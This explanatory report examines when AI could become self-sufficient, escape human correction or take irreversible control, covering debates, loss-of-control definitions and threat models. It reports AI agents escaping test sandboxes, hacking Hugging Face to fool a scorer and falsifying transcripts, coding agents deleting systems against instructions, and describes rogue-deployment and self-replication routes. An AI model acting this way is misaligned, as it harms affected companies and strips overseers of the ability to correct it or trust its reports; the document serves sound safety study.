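AI Impacts argues that a very capable AI that expected to work all this out afterwards would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tried. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own electricity grid or chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade the right specialists to keep working, but it would need nearly all of them, and they are numerous and spread across the world. One reader objected that the author never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses partial solutions. For instance, a few chips can run on solar panels and car batteries, and a remotely operated robot might be able to wire them up after the grid had failed. That would keep a handful of copies going for a while, but it would not give them a chip factory.

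A speaker recorded in *Why They Disagree* argues that human extinction is unlikely because superintelligence will arrive before AI that can maintain itself. The speaker expects that if civilisation collapsed in the meantime, the AI would die out, but some people would survive because, unlike data centres, they can live on what grows nearby.

Cotra argues that AIs might control the world while people still did key physical jobs for them, so safety measures should not wait until AI is self-sufficient. An AI could also reach self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret. Self-sufficiency depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If humans still looked after the power stations when everyone died, an AI that could have run them might struggle to build the robots in time. She expects a confusing period in which AIs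 do most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

### How soon could that happen?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee discuss the reasons for this gap in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk.

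The debate began with robots. Humanoid robots already sell in the thousands, but they are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their AI, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, and human hands are full of touch sensors that no machine matches. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the counterargument that robots might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to their cameras.

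Lee gives even more weight to durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A human body works for decades in all sorts of conditions. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week doesn't pay for itself, however clever it is.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate a yearly doubling of robot production once everyone accepted that the bodies were good enough. This is the slower of the two rates considered earlier for a military build-up. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, it would produce millions in total within a decade, 100 million in about 13 years and a billion in about 16, if none wore out. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so the trend would reach that number within her ten years if it started from today's machines. Lee allows 10 to 20 years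 to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots, which is close to the same curve, but he does not think anyone has the prototype yet. Much of their disagreement about robot numbers is therefore about when this growth can start.

Lee's pessimism comes from watching two earlier technologies. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunch around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Ten years before the debate, Waymo's cars already handled 99% of cases correctly. Getting the remaining 1% right took years, and replacing most taxis will take more years.

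Neither example closely matches chip-making. Delivering lunch earns little, and taxis need permission to carry the public. The firms that supply AI are richer and less regulated, and Cotra expects rules, habits and physical bottlenecks to slow automation there by no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Collier raised the harder case of the thousands of components further up the supply chain, whose production nobody has a strong reason to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn many physical jobs at once, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. That may be right, but AI would still depend on people if even one essential job, however badly paid, were not automated. An AI that wanted independence would have its own motive to automate the remaining jobs, but it would have to justify the spending to somebody.

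Lee expects many gaps in automation to last, because for most tasks a specialised robot is cheaper than a humanoid and a person can do the small part that the robot can't. His examples are climbing telephone poles, working in crawl spaces and repairing equipment at a particular mine in Chile. Automation might cover 95 to 99% of a job, and firms would then expand and hire people for the rest. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, and she wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. She can imagine AI directing a few thousand unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces while robots do everything else. Lee agrees that such an arrangement could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would need far more people.

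The number of essential workers matters a great deal for an AI planning a takeover. Nobody could secretly coerce ten million people, but coercing or recruiting a few hundred might be feasible. An AI that needed 10,000 workers could in theory keep them and kill everyone else. Critch and Tsimerman's definition would count that as omnicide. It would not be extinction, even under the tournament's looser rule, until the AI could replace its captives. A reader of Understanding AI proposed banning humanoid robots, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them, but conceded that rogue nations might build the robots anyway.

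Another obstacle is that chipmaking depends on unwritten knowledge. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know settings and fixes for particular machines that aren't in any book. If AIs faced a similar delay, their chips, which last five to seven years, would wear out long before new ones arrived. The AIs could keep going for longer by stockpiling chips or running fewer copies of themselves. Cotra gave two reasons to expect a shorter delay. Companies will have trained AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and a more capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reason depends on how far automation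 has gone before the disaster. Her second assumes that greater intelligence can make up for missing experience, which nobody has tested on anything like a whole chip factory.

AI might also avoid the robot problem. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. These would replace much of the mining and manufacturing in the table above, and counting humanoid robots would not help anyone foresee them. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way to do something like this, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the task to building a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can fly as efficiently as a bird and land on a branch. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, which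 is one reason why slow progress in robotics would lengthen her forecast but not settle the argument.

Lee said he would move his forecast earlier if humanoid robots became cheap, repairable and numerous, even with poor hands, since factories could fit bigger knobs to their machines. Cotra said she would move hers later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if automation stopped spreading through the chip and power industries.

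### If the AI does not need to survive

All of this assumes that the AI needs to survive. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, while an AI without such goals has less reason to seize resources and therefore less reason to kill everyone. It acknowledges that some humans kill others and then themselves. An AI might also have a goal that a single event would satisfy, or might be working for people who wanted everyone dead, a possibility that Critch and Tsimerman take seriously. In either case, the prospect of its own destruction would not deter it. Humanity would still be extinct, although it would be odd to say that the AI had won.

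An AI that didn't care about its own survival would have no motive to become self-sufficient, but it would still need some self-sufficiency to kill everyone. RAND's team concluded that an AI would have to act again after society began to collapse, to kill the people who survived the first disaster. The AI could do without mines and chip factories, since its existing chips might last long enough, but it would have to keep the electricity on after most power station workers had died.

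## When have AI systems escaped human correction for good?

Escaping human correction takes far less than outliving humanity. People could permanently lose the power to stop or retrain one group of AI systems and still run the rest of the world, whereas an AI that outlived humanity would have to run power stations and, eventually, chip factories.

Nobody has confirmed a case. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., June 2026) examined how outsiders might detect an AI operating beyond human control, and noted that there were no confirmed incidents on which to test its methods. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. That incident went further than any earlier one on public record, but OpenAI still had the model when it ended.

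### Two official definitions

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, describes loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code also lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the list.

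The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition. Its 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. The 2026 edition includes those cases.

The Code has no such condition. It also lists its three abilities with "or" between them, so losing any one is enough. Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, it covers events that have already happened. One coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Nobody could reliably direct either system at that moment, but neither was hard to stop.

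Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such small events. Their better reason is that the Code classifies loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market. They also note that no detailed scenario in the research literature describes such a minor outcome, but this is weak evidence of the drafters' intent because it reflects what researchers choose to write about.

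The two definitions come from different traditions. Barrett and colleagues borrow from the engineering of safety-critical systems, where control means keeping a system within set limits and even a brief excursion beyond them is a loss of control. The Code is close to this usage. The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to the literature on AI takeover, where the worry is that people will never get control back.

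*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control always depends on who holds it and at what level, so one group can lose it while another keeps it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, the developer can't modify or switch off the copies that other people run, but each of those people can modify or switch off their own. By the 2025 report's test, nothing has escaped, because every copy is still under somebody's control. If a thief stole a secret model, the developer would lose control of that copy, but the thief might still be able to direct it.

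### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clear up the confusion by looking at what researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate what the outcome would cost.

The team placed the 12 scenarios on a chart with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it would be to prevent the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. The chart measures both in money, on a scale from 0 to 100:

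position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold rise in cost adds about seven points. The cheapest scenario, at around $30 billion, scores 71, and the four in which humanity dies out score highest.

Two boundaries divide the scale into three categories. The lower boundary is $1.4 billion, or 62 points. It is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of that size. Events below this boundary are "deviations", which cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, and events there are "strict" loss of control. Events between the two are "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and hard but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this category. In one of them, an AI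 locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

A major weakness of the scale here is that the team used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity, so all 12 scenarios lie along the diagonal of the chart. The team reasoned that events that take longer to stop usually cost more. That is sensible for blackouts and pandemics, but it fails for an AI that escapes and then does little harm. Suppose a copy ran on rented servers for ten years, paying the rent by doing small jobs, and nobody could ever find it. Its escape would be permanent, but its low cost would place it among the deviations.

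Real cases so far all appear to belong in the lowest category, as far as anyone has published their costs.

| Case | What the AI did | How it ended | Place on Apollo's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, 2025 | Wiped a production database against instructions | People regained control easily | Deviation |
| OpenAI's Operator, 2025 | Made a purchase without asking the user | The harm was one unwanted purchase | Deviation |
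| Amazon Web Services coding agent, December 2025 | Deleted and rebuilt a live system when the task was a routine bug fix | A 13-hour outage | Deviation, unless losses passed $1.4 billion |
| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | Broke into Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI later quarantined the main model | Deviation by its known damage, though OpenAI took weeks to notice |
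| Claude, reported October 2026 | Took unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Deviation |

The Amazon case comes from Bollinger and colleagues, who stress that the agent was working as designed. The last case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Claude usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. By the Code's literal wording, people had lost the ability to direct the model reliably, though they could still shut it down.

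### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the developer's own account of the most serious case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the problems, and agents stuck on these found ways to leave each other messages. They later got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

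METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, describes the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and 700 of them had worked together on the Hugging Face attack. Their main message board held over 70,000 messages and files.

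The agents already had a general way to work out the answers, although Cotra had assumed that they were trying to steal them. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had reached the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, its scorer made no such check, so the effort did not improve their marks. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reasonably cautions that cheating on a test does not prove a general hostile goal. Some agents refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing.

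At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, most of the attacking agents stopped at once, and according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after another group of agents had broken into its own research systems using keys that the first group had left behind.

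People recovered much of what they had lost. Hugging Face closed the hole the agents had entered through, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said the model had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted". OpenAI also said the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services, Quartz reported.

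Other effects were harder to reverse. The agents obtained some private data, and one group copied private test material from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where anyone might have downloaded it. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators studied also contained false entries about what an agent had done. These looked like small trials, but Cotra can't rule out more extensive falsification that is harder to detect. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

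OpenAI could stop, retrain and replace its model throughout, so the agents had not escaped correction. But it did not know that it needed to act until the alarm was raised, 68 days after the first unauthorised message on 12 May. One internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. In later tests, it found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products. These are OpenAI's own findings, but they suggest that the behaviour could be corrected.

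The Hugging Face incident was not the only one of its kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR said Anthropic had also described agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

A columnist at Semafor wrote after the attack that the idea of friendly AI defending people against rogue AI had a real-world test and "came up short". That is a fair description of OpenAI, whose defences were mostly not running, but less so of Hugging Face. Hugging Face used AI to pick the attack out of the daily noise and then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face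 used GLM-5.2, an openly published model that it could run on its own machines.

### Cotra's "more than 50%"

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, what happened in July seemed to her "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. She has since explained how she thinks such a takeover could happen through the AI company itself.

The first step is a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running inside the company without its knowledge. These agents might then weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring newer, more capable models into the group. Meanwhile, the company would give the same models more and more of its work. Eventually the group could control the company's operations and its development of new AI. If governments and armies depended on the company's AI systems by then, the group could take power over them too.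 In August 2026 Cotra expected agents to be capable of a rogue deployment within about six months. She did not predict a takeover on that schedule, although some readers thought she had.

The percentage is an impression based on how many agents cooperate, how ambitious their goals are, how long they pursue them and how much they deceive. Those measures rose a lot within six months. The remaining steps also depend on other things, including how much authority people hand over and whether anyone notices. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they easily could have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators, and that a later group might not leave such a clear warning. Her argument is strongest at the first step, where the July incident offers direct evidence, and gets more speculative with each later step.

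### AI that pays its own way

Before this incident, researchers mostly pictured an AI escaping by copying itself onto machines that its developer did not own and earning enough money to keep them running. Such an AI would need income, computing power and some way to survive attempts to shut it down, and METR found no decisive barrier to any of these in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It estimated that if such agents took 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Their numbers might grow to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

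This was an analysis of what future systems might do, and experimental evidence has been thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control. Only two studies dealt with self-replication, and their findings conflicted, so the team rated that evidence "speculative". It rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

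The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it is a weak guide to the present. It also found that no study scored high on how well its results would carry over to the real world, a limit that better models will not remove. For the most dangerous abilities, perhaps no study could responsibly score high, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would risk letting it escape.

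The July 2026 agents accidentally supplied some of the missing evidence. They moved through other companies' servers, reused stolen credentials and pooled the computing power of separate test runs. But they were pursuing test scores, and OpenAI reports no attempt to earn money or set up copies of the model elsewhere. The case is therefore better evidence about agents' ability to break in than about their ability to support themselves afterwards.

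It also draws attention to a form of escape in which agents hide inside an AI company. They would not need to earn money, because the company would pay for the computers they run on, and they would have the newest models close at hand. Bollinger and colleagues describe a related danger in ordinary institutions, where an agent with a legitimate job gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. People check its work less carefully because it is useful, and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. The team thinks today's AI systems already have the abilities this requires, while escaping and gathering resources alone requires some that they had not fully shown by June 2026.

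### Would escape be defeat?

Escape alone would not amount to defeating humanity. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, was still found on machines more than a decade later, but it did not defeat humanity. An escaped AI could be far more capable than a worm and still remain a nuisance, like a criminal gang that the police never quite eliminate.

Whether it grew would depend on a race between its earnings and the people hunting it. In simplified form:

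copies next month = copies this month × (1 + share added − share removed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI earns enough to add 20% more copies each month. If defenders remove 25% each month, its population halves in about 14 months. If they remove only 15%, it doubles in about the same time. A modest improvement in detection could therefore decide whether the population grows or shrinks. Eliminating the AI would be harder, since defenders would have to find every copy.

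According to Bollinger and colleagues, an agent at the frontier of capability has to send its requests through a small number of cloud companies, whose records are the most reliable place to look for it. Those records no longer help if the AI can run well enough on machines outside those companies. The team warns that outsiders can see much less of agents that run entirely on local computers.

An escaped AI would also become outdated, perhaps obsolete within a few years. Training a new model costs far more than running an existing one, as Karnofsky assumes in his calculations, so an AI that could pay for its own servers might still be unable to pay for a successor. Its former developer would keep building better models, some of which could take the escaped AI's customers or help search for it. Cotra's route avoids this problem because agents inside the company could recruit each new model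 as it appeared.

### What would make it permanent

An escape could last because people do not know about it. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents might be impossible to detect, trace to their source or recover from. The lack of any confirmed permanent escape is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that none has happened, especially since OpenAI took more than two months to understand what was happening on its own computers. But if people discover a hidden AI, they may be able to shut it down the same day, unless it has also taken over the means of doing so.

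An escape could also last because removing the AI would do more harm than tolerating it. Vermeer's RAND paper found drastic measures such as a global internet shutdown unreliable, and a government would hardly accept the damage they could do to get rid of an AI that was stealing a few hundred million dollars a year. It might accept that damage once the AI threatened millions of lives, but by then the AI could have spread so widely that the measures were even less likely to work. Under the 2026 definition, such an escape would already count as loss of control, although people could in principle still reverse it.

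A third reason is dependence. The operators of a hospital network or an electricity grid might be able to switch off an AI that nobody could retrain, but have no other system to do its work. Chin and colleagues note that losing control at one level need not mean losing it at higher ones. A country could have one such system and still be governed by its people, but if most of its institutions depended on such systems, its people would lose power over society as a whole.

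Hardware limits all of these. Until AI is self-sufficient, an escape can outlast the chips the AI runs on only if people keep supplying it with machines. They could do so because it has deceived them, because it pays them well or because they depend on it.

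## When can people no longer take back control of the world?

AI control is irreversible when people everywhere could not end it even if they all agreed to try. A country that cannot do without one AI system has not reached that point, because its government, courts and army can still start work on a replacement. Since people almost never all agree, real societies could lose control well before that point. Writers propose very different thresholds, largely because they assume different amounts of human cooperation.

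### Unstoppable even by everyone

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set the strictest threshold. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change. This must hold "even if every human in the collective were suddenly in unanimous agreement". A system could still be prepotent if people could alter the course of the change, because that does not count as stopping it.

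People could become unable to take back control from an AI even if it doesn't match them in every skill. The AI might do better research than all the world's scientists and engineers combined, copy itself and consume resources too fast for anyone to respond, or persuade nations to give up what they own. Critch and Krueger compare an AI that copies itself quickly to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent, just by getting past its immune system.

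A system can also become prepotent after its release. A developer might correctly judge that people could stop a product on the day it went on sale, but five years later people might be unable to stop it because it had gained new abilities or spread to more of the world.

Prepotent AI would not necessarily kill anyone. Critch and Krueger expect that a prepotent system picked at random would kill people, because people need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. But developers do not pick systems at random, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care it would take to build one that doesn't kill people.

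### The point of no return

A takeover could become unavoidable long before anyone can see it. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon release their own versions. Conquest might take years, but nobody has time to persuade the rivals to stop.
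- Weak, specialised AIs are spreading through the economy and earning so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- AI is unimpressive except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take warnings seriously.

No AI governs anything in these cases. People might not get a warning from economic statistics either, as Kokotajlo explains in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Speeding up the whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than human workers, and then years of building factories and robots. But a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run might be able to control a political faction from behind the scenes.

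The AI might not even need a faction, because it would be enough to neutralise its opponents, whom Kokotajlo described as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". If a faulty safety method had produced the AI, it could support the respected people who were already saying that the method worked. National news and government reports now cover AI risk, so his description of the opposition is out of date and an AI would have more people to win over.

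Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before economic growth speeds up. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas directly and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to change that, but world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect, and that the point of no return could also come years after AI speeds up growth.

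A reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening, just as whether a falling ball can be stopped depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had meant the influence that people worried about AI currently have. His threshold marks the defeat of that group, who could lose mainly because other people ignored them. If profits made a slowdown politically impossible, humanity would have passed Kokotajlo's point of no return, but AI would not have irreversible control, because people could still slow it down if they united.

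Ryan Greenblatt assumes more cooperation than Kokotajlo and less than Critch and Krueger. He calls an AI "takeover-capable" once plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months could no longer prevent a plausible takeover. Until then, making the danger clear to the world helps a great deal. An AI running secretly inside OpenAI would not qualify if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security. The definition also covers a group of people who could use AI to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention.

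Greenblatt's test depends on what counts as plausible. A sceptic asked what could stop China in the long run if it were the only country able to build powerful AI, since it could put its factories and data centres underground. Greenblatt answered that a delay would count as prevention. That makes the test easier to pass, but repeated delays might only postpone the same takeover. If the few months include the time taken to notice the problem, little time may be left to act, as OpenAI's 68-day delay suggests.

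### Would correction be easier than Carlsmith assumed?

Joe Carlsmith's threshold is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether by one AI system or by many that compete with each other. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021, he reaches it in six steps. By 2070:

1. people can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks;
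2. they have strong incentives to build it;
3. safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones;
4. some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage;
5. this grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power;
6. the result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still treats this as a leading version of the argument. Carlsmith gave the first three steps probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, and the last 95%, each assuming the steps before it. His total was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. By his original numbers, if the first three steps happened, there was roughly a one in four chance of both the damage and the disempowerment. A reader who now takes the first step for granted would get a total of about 8% from the remaining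 steps.

Whether serious damage becomes permanent defeat depends on what Carlsmith calls correction, which means noticing that an AI is seeking power and stopping it. Correction is easy if an AI only tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and much harder once it has copied itself widely. He expects early, containable failures to serve as warnings, and OpenAI's agents had failures of this kind in July 2026.

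Carlsmith doubts that warnings would be enough. Developers who penalise an AI for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they won't detect. More capable systems would also be better at judging which attempts would fail, so warnings could become rarer while the underlying problem stayed the same. He compares the situation to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

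Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought correction would be "a lot easier than the report presumes". He sees society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. China and Amazon have enormous power and goals that many people don't share, but competition and law still constrain them. A rogue AI would likewise face rival AIs, including specialised ones built for cyber defence. It would also need a large share of the world's computing power, which people can cut off, for example with naval blockades of chip shipments or missile strikes on data centres. He added that the public is very cautious about new technology, citing American regulators' pause of the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine over tiny risks.

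Carlsmith's written replies concede that public caution helps, but he thinks competition protects people only if they remain among the competitors. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, even though no single human rules the world and people hold one another in check. He imagines several powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, so evenly matched that none can dominate. Humans could lose all their influence while that balance held. He also thinks that a rogue system, once trained, might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips. Officials might be unsure that anything was wrong, or might find intervention too costly.

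Aschenbrenner's physical measures, like the off switch that Shulman discussed, work best early on. His vaccine example also fits that stage, because the regulators paused a product that society did not yet depend on. Once AI ran the electricity grid, the same caution could discourage people from switching it off, since that would then be the frightening and unfamiliar choice.

### Four questions about switching off

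These thresholds are hard to compare because each is missing different details. A practical test of whether people can still take back control needs to specify who would have to act, what they would lose by acting, how quickly they would have to finish, and which tools they could use that AI does not run.

Consider an invented country that produces $5 billion of goods and services a day, about as much as South Korea, and gradually hands its power grid, payments and logistics to AI. In simplified form:

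cost of switching off = output per day × share lost × days until people can run the systems

| | Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Advises human operators | Runs all three systems, with people on call | Runs all three with equipment it designed |
| Who would have to act | Any single operator | The national government | The government and its main trading partners |
| Share of output lost | 2% | 20% | 70% |
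| Days until people can run the systems | 5 | 60 | 400 |
| Cost of switching off | $0.5 billion | $60 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Tools that AI does not run | Nearly all of them | Manual controls, radios, cash, some trained staff | Old circuit breakers, paper maps, a few retired engineers |

The numbers are invented, but the reasons for the rise are ordinary. Operators retire, and the company saves money by not training replacements. Manual controls are expensive to maintain, so somebody removes them. Warehouses hold less stock because AI predicts demand well. The three systems also come to depend on one another. Power stations need payments to buy fuel and lorries to bring spare parts, while lorries and banks need electricity. The share of output lost rises 35-fold and the recovery time 80-fold, so the total output lost rises 2,800-fold.

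By year 15 the government might rationally tolerate a great deal of harm from the AI. Carlsmith set his threshold for high-impact misbehaviour at $1 trillion of damage. If the AI seemed likely to do another $1 trillion of damage and then stop, switching it off would still cost more. That cost also leaves out the people who would die if water pumps and food deliveries failed for long.

That price depends heavily on whether the AI cooperates. If it does, the government can take back one system at a time, training new staff while the AI keeps services running, and might spend only a small part of the $1.4 trillion. If the government cannot trust the AI, it has to switch everything off at once. A hostile AI could also threaten to stop working. Carlsmith considers bargains in which people share power with AI systems that they depend on too much to remove, but he regards this situation as dire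 and probably unstable, because the systems could keep gaining power.

Even in year 15, the AI's control of the country may not be strictly irreversible. If everyone accepted the losses, they could throw the old breakers and rebuild. They would fail only if the AI also controlled enough force to stop them or could restart the systems against their wishes, or if too few people survived the shutdown to finish rebuilding. Heavy losses explain why people might not take back control, but they don't show that people couldn't.

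### Losing control without a plot

The country in the example could reach year 15 without any AI seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition could take the whole world along a similar path, ending in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' need for people is a less visible reason that matters at least as much. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has pushed many rulers to provide schools and political rights. Dependence on people has limited culture too, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with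 them.

AI that did all this work would remove the need for people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and AI could keep spreading an ideology even after it had ruined every human who believed it. Competition would make it hard to hold back, because a firm that waited for human approval would lose business to one that did not. Employing people also brings wage laws, safety rules and payroll taxes that do not apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would increase the need to replace them. In the invented country, this is one reason recovery takes 400 days by year 15.

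They argue that people might notice they were losing control and still be unable to coordinate, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. For example, voters could ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers would have more money to influence politicians and public opinion. Rapid growth could also make the economy look healthy throughout. CBS News has since covered the idea for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, published in October 2026.

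Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route in her accumulative hypothesis. Smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs interact for years and weaken the institutions that help societies recover. A modest shock then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next until civilisation collapses permanently. She contrasts this with the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, that an existential catastrophe would be one abrupt event, such as an attack by a superintelligence.

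This suggests that people who worry about present-day harms and people who worry about extinction may be looking at different stages of one process. It also makes the turning point hard to find, since any single harm would look recoverable, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say how to set the critical threshold. In her account the economy breaks down, perhaps along with the AI systems, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, the economy may be thriving when people lose their say in it.

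### Could people respond as problems appear?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that work on sudden takeovers is more urgent because slow problems are safer to leave for later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes visible, it may be too late to respond. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to understand it, a strong motive to act and powerful AI to help them.

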